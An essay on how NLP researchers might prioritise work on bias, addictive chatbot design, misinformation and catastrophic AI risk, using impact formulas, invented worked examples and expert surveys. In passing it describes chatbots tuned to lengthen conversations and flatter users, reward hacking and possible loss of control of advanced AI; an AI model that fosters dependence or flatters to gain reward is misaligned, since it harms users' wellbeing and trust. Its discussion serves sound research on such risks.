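impact of a product = sum over its uses of (scale of the use × effect of the use)

Suppose a million people ask a chatbot practical questions and each saves two hours a month. Another 50,000 use it as a companion, and each loses 30 hours a month that they had meant to spend on something else. The net gain is 2,000,000 − 1,500,000 = 500,000 hours a month. These figures are invented, as are those in the other worked examples below.

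Most NLP papers are several steps away from a product. Jin and colleagues distinguish fundamental theory, building-block tools, usable tools and deployed products. They estimate the impact of earlier work through the products it leads to:

impact of earlier research = sum over later products of (chance that the product succeeds × the research's contribution × the product's impact)

A hypothetical new method for training reward models could contribute to two products. The first, a tutoring program, has a 50 per cent chance of success and would save people 500,000 hours, a tenth of which would be due to the method. The method's expected saving is therefore 0.5 × 0.1 × 500,000, or 25,000 hours. The second, a companion app, has an 80 per cent chance of success and would waste 200,000 hours, a fifth of which would be due to the method, for an expected loss of 32,000 hours. Overall, the method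 has an expected net loss of 7,000 hours, although it is not harmful by itself.

Jin and colleagues suggest assuming that theory and building-block tools do more good than harm, because they add knowledge that later technology can use. Chai's work gives some reason to doubt this, because it took a technique for making assistants more helpful and changed the labels to make conversations longer.

Neglectedness enters through marginal impact, the difference that one more unit of work would make:

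marginal impact = impact after the extra work − impact without it

The same researcher could have done something else with the time, so there is also an opportunity cost:

opportunity cost = marginal impact of the best available project − marginal impact of the chosen project

A worthwhile project can therefore still be a poor choice. Jin and colleagues argue that "we should not just do good, but do the best", and they weight a project's impact by the chance that the particular researcher will succeed.

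### One more benchmark or an outside audit

Suppose a researcher has a year to either build another benchmark for stereotypes in language models or run an outside audit of how companion chatbots treat users who want to leave. The table measures harm in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), a unit that Jin and colleagues recommend. One QALY is a year of life in full health, or two years at half health.

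| | Bias benchmark | Audit of a company likely to respond | Audit of a company unlikely to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, in QALYs lost a year | 10,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Share of the harm that success would remove | 0.1% | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of success | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Expected gain, in QALYs a year | 3 | 8 | 1.6 |

The first row represents importance, the second neglectedness and the third tractability. Neglectedness matters because a new benchmark adds little to the many that exist, while hardly anyone has audited how chatbots respond when users say goodbye.

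If the company is likely to respond, the audit is worth 8 QALYs and the benchmark 3, so choosing the benchmark would mean 5 fewer QALYs. If the company will probably ignore the audit, the benchmark is worth 1.4 QALYs more. The two are worth the same when the audit's chance of success is 3.75 per cent. A new fine or court ruling could raise the chance above that point even if the harm and the research stayed the same.

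A change in the benchmark's prospects can also reverse the ranking. If a new law made employers test their hiring systems with the benchmark, its chance of success might rise to 90 per cent and its expected gain to 9, just ahead of the better audit. Both results are about projects rather than harms, so the audit is sometimes the better use of a year even though bias does more damage than pushy chatbots in every column of this example.

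### Where the method struggles

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet calculate these quantities exactly, and they advise against using the framework for high-stakes decisions. Real figures for the table would be very hard to find, especially for the share of each harm that one more project would remove. But the method can still show which unknown matters most. For example, a researcher who accepted the other figures would only have to decide whether the audit had more than a 4 per cent chance of changing the product.

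Very large stakes cause a different problem. Jin and colleagues wrote that preventing human extinction has an impact "near positive infinity", so even a small chance of success would justify considerable effort. If the impact were infinite, any chance above zero would give an infinite expected gain, and a careful plan would score no better than a nearly hopeless one. A plan that might either prevent extinction or hasten it would have no meaningful score. Using a huge but finite number avoids these problems, but the score depends on a tiny probability that nobody can measure.

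Jin and colleagues did not apply this reasoning to their own recommendations. In their table of annual spending by cause, AI safety research comes last at $10 million, compared with $1.3 trillion for luxury goods. Yet their list of priorities for NLP does not include AI safety.

Totals also don't show who bears a harm. A million people losing one hour each gives the same total as a thousand people losing 1,000 hours each (about six months of full-time work per person). Most people would consider the second loss worse, particularly if those thousand were already poor. Jin and colleagues partly allow for this. Their checklist includes a question about which underprivileged groups a technology would benefit. They also suggest judging an action by duties and character as well as consequences, and rejecting it if any of the three makes it completely unacceptable. But they give no way to combine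 these judgements with the formulas.

Their list of priorities also has problems. It follows the UN's Sustainable Development Goals: poverty, hunger, health, education, equality, clean water and clean energy. They call education the fourth most important goal, although the UN numbers its goals without ranking them. The list includes bias under equality but leaves out misinformation and addictive design. For clean water, the only suggestion is to use NLP to raise public awareness of sanitation. People mostly lack clean water because they lack pipes and money, so this project seems to be listed because the goal is important, not because NLP could do much about it.

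The checklist also missed dependence, a harm that now seems obvious. When Jin and colleagues applied it to chatbots and question answering in 2021, they worried that these systems would mainly benefit richer people and English speakers and might replace service workers, but they concluded that the technology could improve its users' lives. They did not mention dependence, although XiaoIce's developers had written about addiction three years earlier.

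### Rules that do not start from totals

People who cause damage are often thought to have a special duty to repair it, even if they could do more good elsewhere. A factory owner who pollutes a river, for example, doesn't fulfil this duty by donating to a malaria charity. In their checklist, Jin and colleagues ask whether a project repairs a problem that NLP created or helps with one that arose outside the field, but they do not say which should come first.

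The best recent evidence of support for this rule is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts on AI risk. The experts assigned high responsibility for nearly all of 24 risks to governments and to developers of general-purpose models. The definition of responsibility included how much someone contributes to the harm, as well as their ability and obligation to address it. One expert compared AI developers to social media platforms, which "should bear the brunt of our concern" about misinformation even though individuals share it. The duty is clearer for a company than for a university researcher who published a method that the company later used.

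Another rule gives priority to the worst off. Philosophers call a version of it prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) applies similar reasoning to countries. It asks whose livelihood is at stake when wealthy people decide which AI risk is most important, and points out that Kenya had misinformation campaigns before large language models existed. This rule needs a limit, because a tiny benefit to the worst-off person could otherwise outweigh a large one to someone slightly better off.

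Blodgett and colleagues argued in their third recommendation that affected communities should have much more say. They wrote that the usual technical fixes leave developers in charge and assume that a system should exist. To show what happens when communities lack a say, they repeated a story from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin about an Apple employee who worked on speech recognition for different kinds of English. When he asked about African American English, his boss replied that Apple's products were for the premium market.

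Blodgett and colleagues recommended participatory design, in which the people affected help to design a system, and pointed to linguists who share control of their research with the communities they study. Someone still has to decide who speaks for a community, and its members may disagree. This approach is hardest to apply to misinformation, since people who believe in a fake cure are among the victims but don't want to be corrected.

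A researcher might instead choose work that suits their unusual skills. Jin and colleagues already account for skill, because their formulas cover only the topics a researcher can pursue and include the chance that this researcher will succeed. Choosing by skill becomes a competing rule when people stop asking whether the work matters. Blodgett and colleagues warned bias researchers against measuring "only what is convenient to measure", and this risk extends to benchmarks, which will be convenient for a field that is good at building them.

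The last rule is to spread effort across harms. Church and colleagues come close to this, since they wanted more research on addictive products without less on bias. Spreading effort protects a field if it has misjudged one harm. Marginal impact can also justify it if early projects on a harm achieve more than later ones. Suppose the first project on bias is worth 100 units, the second 50, the third 33 and so on, while projects on addictive design start at 60 and decline in the same way. After 50 projects on bias and 5 on addictive design, the next one is worth about 2 units on bias and 10 on addictive design. The next 25 projects should therefore all go to addictive design, and later ones should be divided between the two, with bias still receiving more research in total.

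### Bias, addictive design and misinformation under each rule

| Rule | Bias | Addictive design | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair what the field caused | Strong case where NLP systems make or inform decisions | Strong case for chatbots, weaker for features such as infinite scroll | Strong case for falsehoods that models write, weak for human rumours |
| Protect the worst off | People who lose jobs or medical care | Children, and lonely people who can't stop | Countries and languages with little moderation |
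| Let communities decide | Speakers of a dialect choose what to test | Users say how long they want to stay | Difficult, because believers may reject help |
| Use distinctive skills | Measuring how models treat different dialects | Changing reward models and simulating users | Finding and explaining evidence |
| Spread effort | Continue, with less repetition | Expand most | Continue, with more work on use |

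None of these rules clearly ranks one of the three harms above the others, but they differ less on which work to do within each. A test of whether a hiring system rejects speakers of a minority dialect would rank high under all of them, especially if those speakers helped design the test. So would an experiment on whether a different reward model makes it easier for lonely users to end a conversation. For misinformation, a good choice would be a tool that finds evidence for fact-checkers working in a language with few moderators, provided they had asked for it.

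Some projects rank low under all of the rules. Another English stereotype benchmark built for no particular use, or another classifier trained on claims that journalists have already checked, helps no identifiable group and adds to a crowded literature. Researchers could drop many such projects without doing less about bias or misinformation, so the conflict between studying bias and studying addictive design is less severe than critics of the field describe.

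The rules still disagree about some harms. If millions of comfortable adults each waste 20 minutes a day on a feed, the total is enormous, so Jin and colleagues' formula could rank this harm near the top, whereas a rule that protects the worst off would rank it near the bottom. That rule would give more priority to vaccine rumours started by people, because an outbreak would hit poor families hard, but the duty of repair is weak here because NLP researchers did not start the rumours.

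### What researchers and experts worry about

Many researchers think other harms should come before bias, addictive design and misinformation. They fear that people will lose control of advanced AI systems, or that someone will use them to cause mass deaths.

NLP researchers were already divided about this before ChatGPT. In May and June 2022, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 327 people who had recently published at least two papers at ACL venues. Of those who took a side, 58 per cent agreed that understanding artificial general intelligence (AGI), including its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for the field. The survey deliberately left AGI undefined, but the term usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. A similar share, 60 per cent, thought the carbon footprint of large models should be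 a major concern.

Thirty-six per cent of respondents thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The share was 46 per cent among women and 53 per cent among those who identified as part of an underrepresented minority, which suggests that privileged people are not the only ones who worry about this. Michael and colleagues suggested that these groups may be more pessimistic because current technology already harms them disproportionately.

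About 5 per cent of eligible researchers responded to the survey. Americans made up 58 per cent of respondents but 35 per cent of ACL members, and many respondents had found the survey through Twitter. It had no question about addictive design or misinformation, so it can't show how researchers would have ranked AGI against either. Of the respondents, 88 per cent thought the field focused too much on benchmark scores, but respondents had expected only 65 per cent to say so, so researchers who wanted to work on something else may have had more support than they realised.

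Saeri and colleagues produced a newer and broader ranking using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, experts estimated how much harm each risk would do by 2030 if companies and governments took no new precautions. The severity scale ran from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of a catastrophic outcome |
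|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Misinformation ranks among the most severe risks, although the exact order matters little because average severity differs only slightly between them. "Overreliance and unsafe use", which includes emotional dependence on AI, ranked only 20th for severity, but it came eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most.

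The severity scale may explain part of that difference. It covers ten areas of harm, including discrimination, democratic norms, privacy and financial loss, but has no area for loneliness, mental illness or wasted time. It would barely count the harm to someone who loses every evening to a chatbot. Saeri and colleagues suggested that experts may have been worried about things the scale does not fully capture. They also noted that experts rated severity only within their own specialities, and that people may find some risks more vivid when they know less about them.

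"Catastrophic" is also a broad category, which includes a financial loss of $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths. Allcott and colleagues put the harm from overuse of social media at $20.3 billion a year for American users alone, which would exceed $100 billion in five years. The experts might not have counted this harm, because the estimate assigns a dollar value to self-control problems and doesn't measure money that anyone lost. But the two amounts are close enough to show that a "catastrophic" outcome in this study need not resemble extinction.

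Saeri and colleagues acknowledged that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. More importantly for setting research priorities, they did not ask experts how easy each risk would be to reduce. The experts expected modest precautions to reduce every risk, and their estimates of the chance of catastrophe fell most for some of the largest risks. Those risks may be easier to reduce, or the estimates may have fallen further only because they started higher.

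The warnings became more urgent in 2026. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence, as Chivers (2026) reported in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*. A day later, Chivers reported that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training reward models on people's preferences, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

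Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance of AI leading to human extinction at 10 per cent or more and called it "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. These statements make it hard to dismiss the concern as a fringe view, though people who want to slow development do not necessarily want NLP researchers to change subject.

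### Does fear of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics have long complained that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that tech executives who present a choice between apocalypse and redemption are asking people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while the executives get rich. Hao similarly complained that Facebook talked about bias when she asked about misinformation. In both cases, a company supposedly prefers to discuss a problem that threatens its business less.

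Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three experiments with 10,800 members of the public in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, about its present harms or about its benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. Everyone then rated various outcomes.

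The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or job losses, which people still considered more likely than extinction. In the second experiment, participants who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

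Gilardi told the University of Zurich's news service that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'". The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating the result as proof that the complaint is false. Participants in the experiments read five headlines, not years of news coverage, and the experiments measured concern, which people can feel about several things at once. But a researcher who spends a year on loss of control can't spend the same year on companion apps. Testing the complaint properly would mean tracking grants, jobs and PhD topics. Strauss and colleagues found that company researchers had turned towards alignment as their attention to bias declined, but they did not show that the first trend caused the second.

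### Whether catastrophe should come first

One can argue for putting catastrophe first without assuming infinite stakes. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, Nanda's lower figure, and that 10,000 research projects together could remove one-hundredth of that risk. The average project would then remove a millionth of it. With 8 billion people alive, each project would save 8,000,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.000001, or 800, expected lives, without counting future generations. Few projects on bias or addictive design could plausibly match that.

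Extinction is also irreversible. An employer can replace a biased CV filter and compensate the people it rejected, but nobody would be left to learn from a mistake that caused extinction. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) defends attention to such risks against a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about AI doomsday. Its title suggests that a big enough disaster deserves attention even if it isn't very likely. NLP researchers are also well placed to help, because many of the systems that cause this fear are language models.

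The opposing case starts by questioning the assumption that an average project removes one-millionth of the risk. If it removes one ten-billionth instead, it saves 0.08 lives, or perhaps three healthy years, which is less than the better audit saves in the earlier example. No experiment can show which figure is right, and a project that accidentally made AI more capable might increase the risk. Research on present harms gives quicker feedback. After changing a hiring system, an engineer can measure whether the gap between groups has closed.

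Fairness is another reason to address present harms. People are already losing jobs, money and sometimes their lives, and *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* objects to wealthy people trying to minimise future suffering while ignoring what others endure now. It does not dismiss the risk of extinction, but denies that this risk should automatically come first. The argument is somewhat weaker if the catastrophe is only a few years away, because it would then kill the same people the critics want to protect.

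Suspicion of companies' motives is a weaker objection. A warning can be convenient for an executive and still be true, and the researcher who resigned from Anthropic was not promoting its products. But the motive matters when a company offers work on future risks instead of fixing a present one.

Neither present harms nor catastrophic risk has a strong enough claim to justify moving every researcher to it. Even if catastrophic risk deserves far more effort, each additional researcher is likely to contribute less, and a specialist in dialects may have much more to offer on hiring systems than on loss of control of AI. NLP researchers also shouldn't leave catastrophic risk to the companies that build the systems just because present harms exist, since those companies have a commercial interest in what the research finds.

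Some projects would serve both aims. Saeri and colleagues listed persuasion and manipulation among dangerous capabilities, and mentioned reward hacking in their definition of misaligned AI. A chatbot that learns to flatter because users reward flattery is a small, measurable example. Research on stopping this would help lonely users now, and might help developers control more powerful models later. But an audit of a CV filter does very little to prevent a loss of control over AI, and a researcher who expects that loss within a few years could reasonably leave the audit to a colleague.
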